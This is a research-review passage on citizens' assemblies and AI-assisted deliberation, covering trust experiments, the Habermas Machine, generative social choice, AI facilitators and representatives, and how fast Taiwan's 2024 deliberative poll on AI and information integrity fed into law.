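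When the account mentioned that graduates were over-represented by 5 percentage points, the gain in fairness fell to 0.9. Germann also tested surpluses of 20 points, and surpluses of people who disagreed with the respondent about the plan. Larger imbalances could eliminate the gain.

Real assemblies often have imbalances of 5 to 20 points, so few of them would get the full benefit if the public knew the figures, which it usually doesn't. Germann notes that the Irish assembly of 2016–18 had too many middle-class and highly educated members, and that the Irish media hardly discussed it. An assembly on AI might get more scrutiny, because a company that disliked its conclusions would have good reason to publicise any imbalance.

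People may care more about similarities that the usual quotas leave out than about demographic ones. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, showed 1,151 people in the UK pairs of invented assembly members and asked which one would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing the respondent's party mattered far more than any demographic trait. For a climate assembly, sharing the respondent's level of concern about climate change mattered most. When a second group of 576 people saw both, party mattered most, followed by climate concern and then the demographic traits.

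Kalayci and colleagues then used the first group as a pool of volunteers and drew simulated assemblies from it. Quotas on demographics and party reproduced the pool's range of climate views no better than a plain random draw. Reproducing that range required a quota on climate concern itself. By the same logic, an assembly on AI would need a quota on attitudes to AI. However, the study measured whether people felt that a member represented them, not whether they trusted the assembly. A survey in Northern Ireland by Pow, van Dijk and Marien found that people who saw members as "people like me" trusted mini-publics more, but a survey cannot show which came first.

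A Finnish experiment makes the fairness of the process look less important. It concerned a citizens' jury of 33 people that the environment ministry commissioned in 2021 to comment on climate policy. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, surveyed 2,992 people, most of whom read one of 16 descriptions of the jury. Some descriptions mentioned that university researchers had organised the jury, that its members reflected the population, or that they had questioned experts. None of these details changed overall trust in the jury, though the one about membership made people more likely to think that the jury represented diverse views and would influence decisions.

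The Irish and Finnish results are compatible if learning about a flaw lowers trust more than learning about an ordinary strength raises it. The Irish respondents read exact figures for the imbalance, shortly after a passage that asked them to think about how the decision was made. The Finnish respondents read a line or two of reassurance about a jury that probably already sounded respectable. If this explanation is right, organisers gain little trust by advertising a fair lottery but could lose a lot if the lottery is unfair.

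### Liking the result and knowing about it

In the Finnish experiment, only an excerpt from the jury's recommendations, with its reasons, raised overall trust. Average trust was about 5.6 out of 10 among people who read the excerpt and 5.2 among those who did not. This could mean that people trust a body more once they know what it has produced. But the excerpt called for cheaper climate-friendly food and opposed artificially raising the price of any other food. That is easy to like, so it was a weaker test than a recommendation to tax meat would have been. Readers may only have been rewarding a result they agreed with, but Himmelroos and colleagues found no significant difference between people who wanted stronger climate policy and people who didn't, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

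Pilet and colleagues tested more directly whether people support assemblies because they expect to like the result. They told half of their respondents what share of people in their country agreed with statements about the European Union, immigration and social benefits. An assembly drawn by lot should roughly share the majority's opinion, so people who learn that they are in the majority have a selfish reason to want one.

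The effect was real but small. On immigration, support was about 0.35 points higher among respondents with the most compatriots on their side than among those with the fewest. On social benefits the difference was 1.38 points, but it was even larger among people who had not seen the figures, so the information can't have caused it. Perhaps people who favor social benefits also tend to favor assemblies.

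These figures probably understate how much the outcome of an assembly matters. Pilet and colleagues measured what people expected of a hypothetical assembly rather than how they felt about one that had just ruled for or against them. The two Irish experiments left out people on the winning side. Germann and colleagues accept that the surest way to make a decision look legitimate is for as many people as possible to agree with it.

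Among people who dislike the decision, the evidence favours a fair-looking process over the other explanations. In Ireland, adding an assembly that mirrored the population improved ratings by about 60% of a standard deviation. Ratings were about 20% of a standard deviation higher when the government followed an assembly's advice than when it overruled it, though part of that difference may have nothing to do with the government. In Finland, the effect of reading the jury's recommendation was about 17% of a standard deviation. This is only a rough ranking, since the experiments differed in country, policy and wording. They also measured how people felt minutes after reading a few paragraphs, whereas people on the losing side of a real decision may have years to grow resentful or to forget.

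### Whether trust grows with age

It isn't obvious that any of this takes years to arrange. A country could give its first assembly a well-balanced membership and promise a referendum on its proposals. Government action is the most likely to take years, because people may not believe a promise to act on an assembly's advice until they have seen a government keep such a promise.

Pilet and colleagues also counted the national and regional assemblies each country had held since 1990 and found almost no correlation (0.03) between that number and support. Ireland did not stand out, even though its assemblies had led to famous votes on marriage and abortion. Support was highest in French-speaking Belgium and lowest in Denmark and Norway.

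That is weak evidence against the idea that trust accumulates, because it compares different countries at one moment instead of following one country over time. The number of assemblies a country has held is also a poor measure of public familiarity if few people have heard of them. Pilet and colleagues say their result could mean either that past assemblies did not make people familiar with the idea or that familiarity does not affect support. Governments may turn to assemblies when voters are unhappy, which would distort the comparison.

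People can get to know these bodies fairly quickly, as Ireland shows. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the 2016–18 assembly, and around half could identify basic features such as random selection. In the late 2022 experiment, 88% of respondents had heard of the general idea. The questions and samples differed, so these figures don't measure growth. People who know about assemblies can still reject what they propose, as the failed Irish referendums of 2024 showed.

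In the two Irish experiments, an assembly whose advice parliament followed raised fairness ratings by about 1.2 points in 2020–21 and 1.7 points two years later. This difference does not show that trust rose over time, because the second experiment described the assembly as closely matching the population, which is reason enough to expect a larger effect.

The claim that people come to trust a body more as it ages is therefore unproven. Researchers could test it well by asking the same questions every year of residents of German-speaking Belgium or Paris, and of residents of similar places without a standing body. They would need to separate people who know of the body from those who don't, and record whether politicians had acted on its advice between surveys.

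This weakens the case for starting early but does not defeat it, because a country may still need years to give its assembly a legal role and to show that governments act on its advice. People who want to build assemblies now would do better to base their argument on those two tasks.

### When AI takes part

Plans to speed up deliberation with AI depend on people being willing to join in. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, found that many are less willing once they hear that AI is involved, an effect they call the *AI penalty*. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people chosen to be representative of German adults. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or flagging abuse. AI did three of the tasks and human moderators did the other three.

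When humans did the task, 47.4% of answers were on the willing side of the scale, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share expecting good deliberation fell from 56.9% with humans to 47.5% with AI. Both effects were modest, at about 0.3 points on the seven-point scales, but they appeared for many of the 12 tasks. People particularly disliked having AI summarise material, organise arguments or combine opinions, the jobs researchers most want to give it. They objected much less to AI fact-checking.

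Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 761 people who had shown little or no interest at least once to explain why, and used a language model to sort the answers. Distrust or fear of AI accounted for 45%, and a preference for dealing with humans for another 13%. AI's involvement put people off more if they saw AI as risky. It did not put off those who expected AI to benefit society, and some of them were more willing to take part when AI was involved.

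This unevenness could distort an assembly's membership. If half the public is wary of AI and the whole drop in willingness comes from that half, their rate would fall from 47.4% to 32.6%, and they would make up 41% of the volunteers instead of 50%. The usual quotas would probably miss this, because the divide does not follow education or other demographic lines. The imbalance might not matter much on most subjects, but an assembly meant to decide how far to trust AI would start with too many people who already trusted it.

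People who have used such systems tend to be more positive. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 181 people in which AI interviews, together with a display of other people's experiences, increased trust and made the decision process seem more legitimate. Participants in an earlier experiment by Tessler and others preferred AI-assisted results to human ones. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that such studies require or pay people to take part, whereas a real invitation is easy to refuse. Both findings can be true if people are wary beforehand and reassured afterwards, in which case the difficulty is persuading sceptics to take part. Neither experiment tested whether outsiders on the losing side would accept a decision reached with AI's help.

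The German figures may already be out of date because the use of AI has spread so quickly since early 2025. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that attitudes could worsen if AI takes people's jobs, improve if it makes them better off, or stop mattering once AI seems ordinary. An assembly that depended on AI moderators would be vulnerable to swings in attitude, which would be most likely while the public was arguing about AI.

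## What experiments with AI-mediated deliberation found

The best-known system for AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which a team mostly from Google DeepMind built to write statements that a divided group can accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Each participant exchanges text with the software in private, and participants never talk to one another.

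### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people considers a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" One round takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion, typically about 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging only from what that person wrote.
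4. The software holds an election using the predicted rankings, and the group sees the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, then each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The members rank those too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The election uses the Schulze method, whose pairwise comparisons stop near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. In their 2026 assessment of the system, Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements people endorsed. The second model's accuracy is therefore very important. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If so, the group might never see a draft those people would have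 liked.

### What the 2024 experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write the group's statement, with a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after critiques. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, but people still agreed more with the machine's after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

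People modestly preferred the machine's statements to those written by amateurs. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, because the machine took seconds and the humans took several minutes. The machine ran on Chinchilla, an old and fairly small language model, so a current system might write better statements.

Participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the original 64–68% of the time. In a separate test, they also ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions that ignored them, so the critiques helped and participants weren't just favouring the latest version.

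The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

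Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, so reading other people's views does not explain this convergence. But the benefit may not depend on AI, since an exploratory analysis found that groups converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won.

Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but minority views were not neglected in the statements. The researchers used software to estimate where each text lay between the two sides. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total, and their estimated weight was 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. This result comes from very small groups, though, in which someone outnumbered four to one still supplies a fifth of the text the model reads.

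The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for assemblies, selected them to match the UK population. They met online for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose about as much as in the earlier experiments. On five questions, opinion also shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

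Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, which might suggest a biased model. The researchers checked whether groups moved further in one direction when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is reassuring, but the test could miss a bias that affected every group equally. The event also had no experts or fact-finding, so it tested only one stage of a real assembly. It lasted three hours, while the OECD recommends four days.

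### Whether agreement is the right goal

No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments, and most published criticism concerns the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two objections. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choices about training data, what to maximise and how to combine opinions all build a view of what deliberation is for into the system. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

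The machine's designers reply that a group statement need not hide disagreement, because it can set out what the group accepts and where it remains divided. They concede that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person. It is still unclear whether people need that trust to carry out an agreement later.

A modern model can read a thousand opinions at once, but the 2026 assessment warns that maximising approval across so many people could produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether the model had invented some of the views it reported. The proposed remedy is to merge opinions in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the model would write a statement for each table, then merge the statements ten at a time. Residents could inspect the result at every stage.

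Merging in stages could still lose a minority's view. If a tenth of the residents share an unusual view and are spread evenly across the tables, each table has one of them. If every table's statement leaves out views held by only one member, the opinion of 100 people is lost before the first merge.

### A statement for every sizeable group

Generative social choice avoids this problem by using several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) seek a short list of statements that represents every sizeable group with a common view. A group is sizeable if it has at least *n*/*k* members, where *n* is the number of people and *k* is the number of statements. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs at least 20 members.

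The formal condition is *balanced justified representation*. Each of the *n* people is assigned to one of the *k* statements on the list, with the same number of people per statement (to within one). The list fails if there is a statement, on the list or not, that a group of at least *n*/*k* people all rate at or above a certain level, while they all rate their assigned statements below that level.

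To meet this condition, a language model writes the statement that *n*/*k* of the people can support most strongly, with the group's support measured by its least enthusiastic member. The software assigns those people to the statement and repeats the process with the remaining people until the list is full.

An invented example shows how this differs from a majority summary. Ten people discuss AI in hospitals, and there is room for two statements. Statement A is that hospitals should use AI diagnosis to cut waiting times, B is that they should use it because it catches more illness, and C is that a doctor must make every diagnosis. The table shows how people rate each statement from 0 to 6.

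| People | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five supporters of AI diagnosis | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| One person in between | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Four opponents | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If a rating of 4 or more counts as approval, A and B have six approvals each and C has five. A summary made of the two most popular statements would contain A and B, and so would not represent the four opponents. Generative social choice also picks A first, because five people rate it 6, and assigns the five supporters to it. Among the remaining five people, the four opponents and the person in between, the lowest rating is 4 for C and 0 for both A and B, so the method picks C second.

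If the fifth person had rated C at 0, the four opponents would have been one short of the required five, and the guarantee would not have covered them. With a list of three statements, it would have covered the four on their own, because the required group size would have been ten divided by three, which is less than four.

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, using GPT-4o. They collected views from 100 US residents, reduced them to five statements and assigned a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". That is a very good result on such a divisive subject. But a parliament can't decide which law to pass from a list of conflicting statements alone, so somebody still has to bargain or vote.

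*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. The original proof assumes that the model predicts people's ratings perfectly, but in tests GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on the seven-level scale. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's 2025 follow-up, which shares the main title *Generative Social Choice*, proves a weaker guarantee that allows for such errors and degrades gradually as they grow.

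Boehmer and colleagues also limit the total length of the list, so a large group can use its share of the words on several statements. A summary can misrepresent the public by giving a minority too much space as well as too little. They point out that if nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, a list with one equally long statement for each side is misleading. With 100 words available, their rule would give the nine about 90.

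### Minority views in ordinary summaries

Most organisers would ask a chatbot to summarise the responses, with no such guarantee. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. For two of the questions, 1,000 Americans each wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. A smaller model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

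Every summarising model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups differed by 0.002 at most, so chance does not explain the gap. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall quality.

Some of this gap may arise because self-described minorities often expressed uncertainty, which is hard to summarise, and many held fairly common views. But when the researchers used software to find unusual opinions, the summaries represented those less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04. The scores are imprecise, since the scoring model's correlation with human judgements was only about 0.48. Summaries stopped improving once a model had read about 100 opinions, which is a problem for plans to consult millions.

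### AI in a live discussion

AI can also help people prepare to talk to one another. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy by text in groups of three.

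Discussions held after people used the chatbot scored higher on qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than discussions held after the video, which would put a typical chatbot group ahead of about 62% of the video groups. The difference was nearly as large compared with writing alone, and it came from groups whose members disagreed. The same language model served as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards people who had picked up its way of arguing. But Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and a sample of human ratings, and found good agreement.

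Results were less encouraging when AI joined the discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, divide $7,200 of real money among charities. The groups had five minutes to discuss each choice. In the larger of two studies, each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised and one with an AI that intervened when, for example, nobody was giving reasons.

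Neither AI facilitator significantly improved agreement, perhaps because the groups already agreed so much. But both changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the intervening facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one than with no AI. Nobody had told the model to disfavour that charity. Transcripts suggest that the AI often repeated one member's unusual proposal, making the proposal seem more official. Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but differences this large are unlikely to arise by chance.

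Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But speaking turns were no more equal with one than without, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. An organiser who relied on satisfaction surveys would have concluded that the AI made the discussion fairer and missed its effect on the money.

Designers also worry about the values built into a model. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that language models lean towards Western cultural values and tend to flatter users, which can strengthen extreme views. A mediator that talks to each person privately might do this without anyone else noticing. The risk is greater still if participants don't know that some members of the group are machines. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that AI agents with no special role could shift a group's consensus just by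 taking part repeatedly. An outsider may think that people reached this consensus on their own.

### AI representatives for absent users

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that goes further by letting people stay out of the deliberation altogether. An AI representative interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and then deliberates on the user's behalf. The agent looks for open discussions at intervals the user has chosen, joins those its notes seem to cover and writes an opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose group statements. All the agents rank the proposals, and the Schulze method picks a winner, which can change whenever someone joins or edits an opinion.

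When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. That is about 15 per agent, far more than most people would have had time to write.

The agents often seemed to express the underlying model's views more than their users'. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

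This evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the users what they would have said. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who completed one may already have held more distinctive views. A direct test would be to interview a random sample of absent users on the same question, before they saw what their agents had written, and compare their answers with their agents'.

Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email pointed out an action that might misrepresent the user's views. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. When a correction updated an agent's notes, it didn't change the agent's opinions in earlier discussions. A user with an active agent could therefore have dozens of old mistakes to find and fix one by one.

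Low and colleagues also found that a model given the same opinions can write very different statements depending on the prompt. Asking it to be specific raised the score for how easily a policymaker could act on the statement from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 according to one AI judge, and from 1.4 to 2.9 according to another. The judges disagreed about whether the specific statement was more representative than the ordinary one. Where a judge gave a clear verdict, one favoured the specific statement 26% of the time and the other 87%. An organiser could therefore change a "consensus" statement by adding a few words to the prompt, then choose an AI judge that rates the new version favourably.

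Neither Low and colleagues nor Parisi and colleagues tested a deliberately slanted prompt, so it is unknown how far a dishonest organiser could push a group. Publishing the prompt would help guard against this, as would letting opposing sides run the same opinions through their own prompts and compare the statements.

### Practising on recorded voices

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to teach people how to find agreement while they write policies themselves. An AI interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and whether companies should hire domestic workers first. Users draft a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each of the 90 would support it. Users can then click on an interviewee, hear clips of that person explaining their experiences in their own voice, and revise the draft.

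In a trial with 44 university students, one group saw how predicted support changed and heard voices giving reasons, while the control group saw only the changes in support. Students who heard the reasons rated their understanding of others higher, at 5.6 compared with 4.7. Their policies also acknowledged opposing views more often, averaging 0.59 out of 1 compared with 0.31. Differences in overall quality fell just short of statistical significance.

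Both groups ended with about the same predicted support, roughly 70–75%. Some control students reached that level by making their drafts vaguer, and one described adding words that masked the statement's meaning. This is false consensus, because predicted support rose without anyone settling the disagreement. Any system that rewards only approval gives the writer, human or model, the same incentive to be vague.

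Hearing the reasons behind a disagreement may exercise some of the "muscles" that Chwalisz and colleagues want assemblies to train. But the students spent only 30 to 45 minutes on the task, and the trial did not test whether they later got better at reaching agreement with real people. The support for the students' drafts was also only predicted by the model. It had matched the interviewees' stated positions on the original policies 82% of the time, but its accuracy on the new drafts is unknown.

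### What could change when the result counts

The Habermas Machine experiments measured opinions immediately before and after the sessions. Most of the change in policy views at America in One Room had disappeared ten months after the weekend of discussion, so agreement reached in an hour could fade at least as quickly.

The experiments also gave participants little reason to be dishonest. No law depended on what the groups wrote. Even in the charity experiment, the money came to about $25 per group, and participants could not keep any of it. In a dispute over who may build the most powerful AI systems, companies and campaigners would have much more to gain from misleading the mediator. Tessler and colleagues say they have not answered whether participants would act in good faith when the political stakes are real.

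Voting on rankings offers some protection against exaggeration. For example, five people might prefer strictness levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for an AI rule, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the group adopts the average, the result is 4.8, but the last person can raise it to 5.4, closer to the 7 they want, by claiming to want 10. If each person instead ranks the options by closeness to their stated preference, 5 beats every alternative in a pairwise vote, whether the last person says 7 or 10.

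The critique stage may again give participants a reason to misrepresent their views. Minority opinions had more weight in the revised statements than in the first ones, probably because people on the losing side objected. This is good when the objections are sincere, but once participants learn that objecting works, even someone who is content with the first draft has a reason to object to it.

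## How quickly a deliberation can be set up

The laboratory experiments on AI mediation took minutes or hours, but the researchers had recruited the participants beforehand and nobody had to act on what the groups agreed. A government consulting citizens about AI has to find the citizens and arrange for somebody to respond to them, and these two steps take up most of the schedule.

### From commitment to reply

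DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, part of a guide for public authorities, gives minimum times for most of the steps. The table adds what usually determines how long each step takes.

| Phase | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and design | At least two months | Agreement among politicians, hiring an operator |
| Lottery | Up to two more months | Sending 10,000–30,000 invitations and waiting for replies |
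| Sessions | At least four full days, often spread over several months | Members' free weekends |
| Official reply | No standard time | The authority's willingness to act |

On these figures, the first session comes about four months after the start, and an assembly that met on two weekends could finish in the fifth month. Few national assemblies are that short. According to DemocracyNext, many meet for 15 to 25 days. Meeting for 20 days on alternate weekends takes about four months, not counting the time before the first session.

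The estimate of two months for mandate and design applies only if an authority already wants an assembly. The seven national and provincial assemblies that ended in a decision took an average of 14 months to get from a politician's promise to a first meeting. The authority will probably also have to run a tender to choose an outside operator. DemocracyNext says that places with a permanent assembly can avoid the tender by building up their own independent secretariat.

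DemocracyNext's *The Governance of a Citizens’ Assembly* (2023) has organisers choose speakers and settle the briefing material between three months and one month before the first session, while the lottery is under way. Even if software wrote the briefing in an afternoon, the assembly would still have to wait for the lottery.

The guide recommends only that the authority respond "in a timely manner". A minister can write a reply in weeks, but for those seven assemblies, governments and voters took another 20 months on average to reach a decision.

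### Assemblies during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave organisers a reason to work quickly and prevented them from meeting in person. In Oregon, the nonprofit Healthy Democracy ran an online assembly on the state's recovery in July and August 2020. Its 36 members read written testimony, questioned experts and deliberated in seven two-hour sessions, according to the published recommendations (Healthy Democracy, 2020). Clinton School's *Park, Richards Publish Research on Oregon Citizens’ Assembly Pilot on COVID-19 Recovery* dates the recommendations' release to 27 August, less than two months after the assembly began and 172 days after Oregon's governor declared a state of emergency.

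The organisers saved time partly by holding only seven two-hour sessions. That makes 14 hours, about a third of the 40 that DemocracyNext treats as a minimum. Healthy Democracy also convened the assembly as a pilot, so it did not have to wait for legislators to pass a law, but no law obliged legislators to respond. It kept a fairly demanding lottery, with quotas for party registration and voting frequency, among other things. The quota on voting frequency is a rough way to limit the share of seats that go to people who follow politics closely.

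Experience also helped. Gastil, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Convening a Minipublic During a Pandemic* that the organisers had spent ten years running the Citizens' Initiative Review, Oregon's panel on ballot measures. They had to learn how to work online, but they already knew how to run a lottery, brief a panel and get 36 strangers to write something together.

In July 2020, South Australia's government and the firm democracyCo invited 250 leaders of multicultural communities to online forums, with two three-hour video meetings of 30 to 40 people (Participedia, *Citizens' Voices & Values on Covid-19*). Inviting known leaders is much faster than holding a lottery, and the leaders could speak directly to officials. But this approach left out people who belong to no organised community. McMaster University (2024) evaluated Oregon's assembly alongside others from the same period, including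 one in Bristol and a panel for the Scottish Parliament. The Scottish panel had an advantage over Oregon's assembly because a parliament had asked for its views.

Technology does not guarantee a quick start. In 2024 Deschutes County in Oregon held an assembly on youth homelessness that used new software from researchers at MIT. *Thanks for giving me hope*, a report on the event, says that the 30 members met for four and a half days between 14 September and 6 October. Planning the assembly had taken nearly a year, according to democracy.community. DemocracyNext planned it with six other organisations and public bodies, and software does little to speed up agreement among seven partners.

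### Taiwan's assembly in an afternoon

The fastest well-documented case about AI itself is Taiwan's. On 23 March 2024, its Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberative poll on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity" (keeping information accurate and reliable when anyone can make a convincing fake). The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes how the poll worked.

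Seven experts met on 6 February to advise on the reading material and suggest speakers. The government then sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers from 111, a number reserved for official messages, and received 1,760 valid replies. Organisers balanced the sample by sex, age and region. On the day of the deliberation, 447 people joined video discussions in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people who work with digital technology. Stanford's software gave people turns to speak, timed them and prompted those who had gone quiet. Each group sent two questions to a panel of AI scholars.

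The main dates are as follows.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Days from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Experts meet to prepare | 46 before |
| 23 March | Citizens deliberate | 0 |
| 17 April | Ministry puts the results to AI companies | 25 after |
| 9 May | Cabinet approves an anti-fraud bill | 47 after |
| 12 July | Legislature passes the bill | 111 after |
| 31 July | Law takes effect | 130 after |

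Ten weeks passed between the expert meeting and a discussion of the results with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which is very quick. After ten weeks, an assembly that followed DemocracyNext's guide would still have been choosing its members by lottery.

One drawback of the quick setup was that fewer than one in 100 of the people who got a text replied, compared with a combined response rate of about 82% for Mongolia's first national poll. Those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI or unusually trusting of the government. The discussion was also short. If the small groups had three hours in all, each of ten members had 18 minutes to speak, or four and a half minutes on each of the four topics.

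In the results that *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports, opinions hardly changed. After deliberation, 89% of participants wanted platforms to use new technology to detect AI-generated content, up 2.6 percentage points. Participants also did better on factual questions and found the subject more complicated than they had expected. Because more than 85% already agreed before deliberating, the ministry could have learned nearly the same thing from an ordinary poll. A harder question, such as who may build the most capable systems, would probably need more than an afternoon.

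### Whether the assembly produced the law

The anti-fraud law contains measures that participants wanted. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reports that the bill would require large advertising platforms to help identify and remove fraudulent content or face heavy fines. The ministry adds that advertisements showing an AI-generated image of a person would have to be labeled as such. It presents these duties as matching the public's expectations.

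But the government had been working on fraud for much longer than 111 days. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, the cabinet wrote its anti-fraud strategy in July 2022 and revised it in May 2023. The law took two years from the first strategy, about as long as the quicker cases in Ireland and France. The assembly's stated purpose also differed from the law's. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced it in *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* as an event about AI and large platforms, while most of the law concerns prison sentences, banks and police powers.

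So the assembly more likely strengthened a few clauses of a bill that was already coming, or made them easier to defend. That is useful, and it suggests that a deliberation can get a quick result if it is held when a suitable bill is about to reach parliament. But that takes luck or good timing, and this case is no evidence that a government can go from a fresh question to a new law in under four months.

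### How Polis groups opinions

Admirers of Taiwan's speed often credit vTaiwan, an online consultation process. Volunteer programmers and officials started it in the winter of 2014–15, after students occupied the parliament over a trade agreement. Its best-known tool is Polis, an open-source program for mapping opinion in large groups. In 2015 vTaiwan used Polis for a dispute over Uber, and the government wrote new rules for app-based taxis the following year.

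In Polis, participants write short statements such as "Drivers should carry passenger insurance" and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They cannot reply to one another, which leaves little opportunity for quarrels.

1. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and records +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
2. It finds the two directions in which the rows differ most, a technique called principal component analysis, and uses them to place each person on a flat map. People who vote alike end up close together.
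3. It divides the map into a few clusters, usually between two and five.
4. It looks for statements that set one cluster apart from the others, and for statements that every cluster supports.

For the last of these searches, Polis in effect multiplies together the shares of people who agree in each cluster. Suppose 100 people form one cluster of 80 and another of 20. Statement X has the support of 75 people in the large cluster and two in the small one. Statement Y has the support of 56 people in the large cluster and 14 in the small one.

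| | Large cluster | Small cluster | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 94% | 10% | 77% | 0.09 |
| Statement Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement X would win a simple vote, but Polis ranks statement Y far higher because both sides find it acceptable. This gives participants who want attention for their statements a reason to write ones their opponents might accept. Weinberg notes that participants can also watch the clusters form as the votes come in.

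Polis's clusters represent only the people who took part, and a minority too small to form its own cluster is absorbed into a larger one. Polis also records what people agree with but not why, so someone still has to turn the popular statements into a coherent policy.

### What Taiwan had already built

The March 2024 assembly used a random sample and ran on Stanford's software rather than Polis, so it drew little directly on vTaiwan's software. In a conversation published by SayIt, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, contrasted the random sampling with vTaiwan's self-selected participants.

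The indirect help from earlier work was much greater. In *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, a transcript of the April meeting from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang describes a 2023 round of deliberation that combined Polis online with workshops in Taipei and Tainan. Its results went into a set of principles for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* lists how to identify genuine information, now that AI can generate so much information, as one of the three main concerns from that round. The ministry therefore had its 2024 topic before it began to prepare the assembly.

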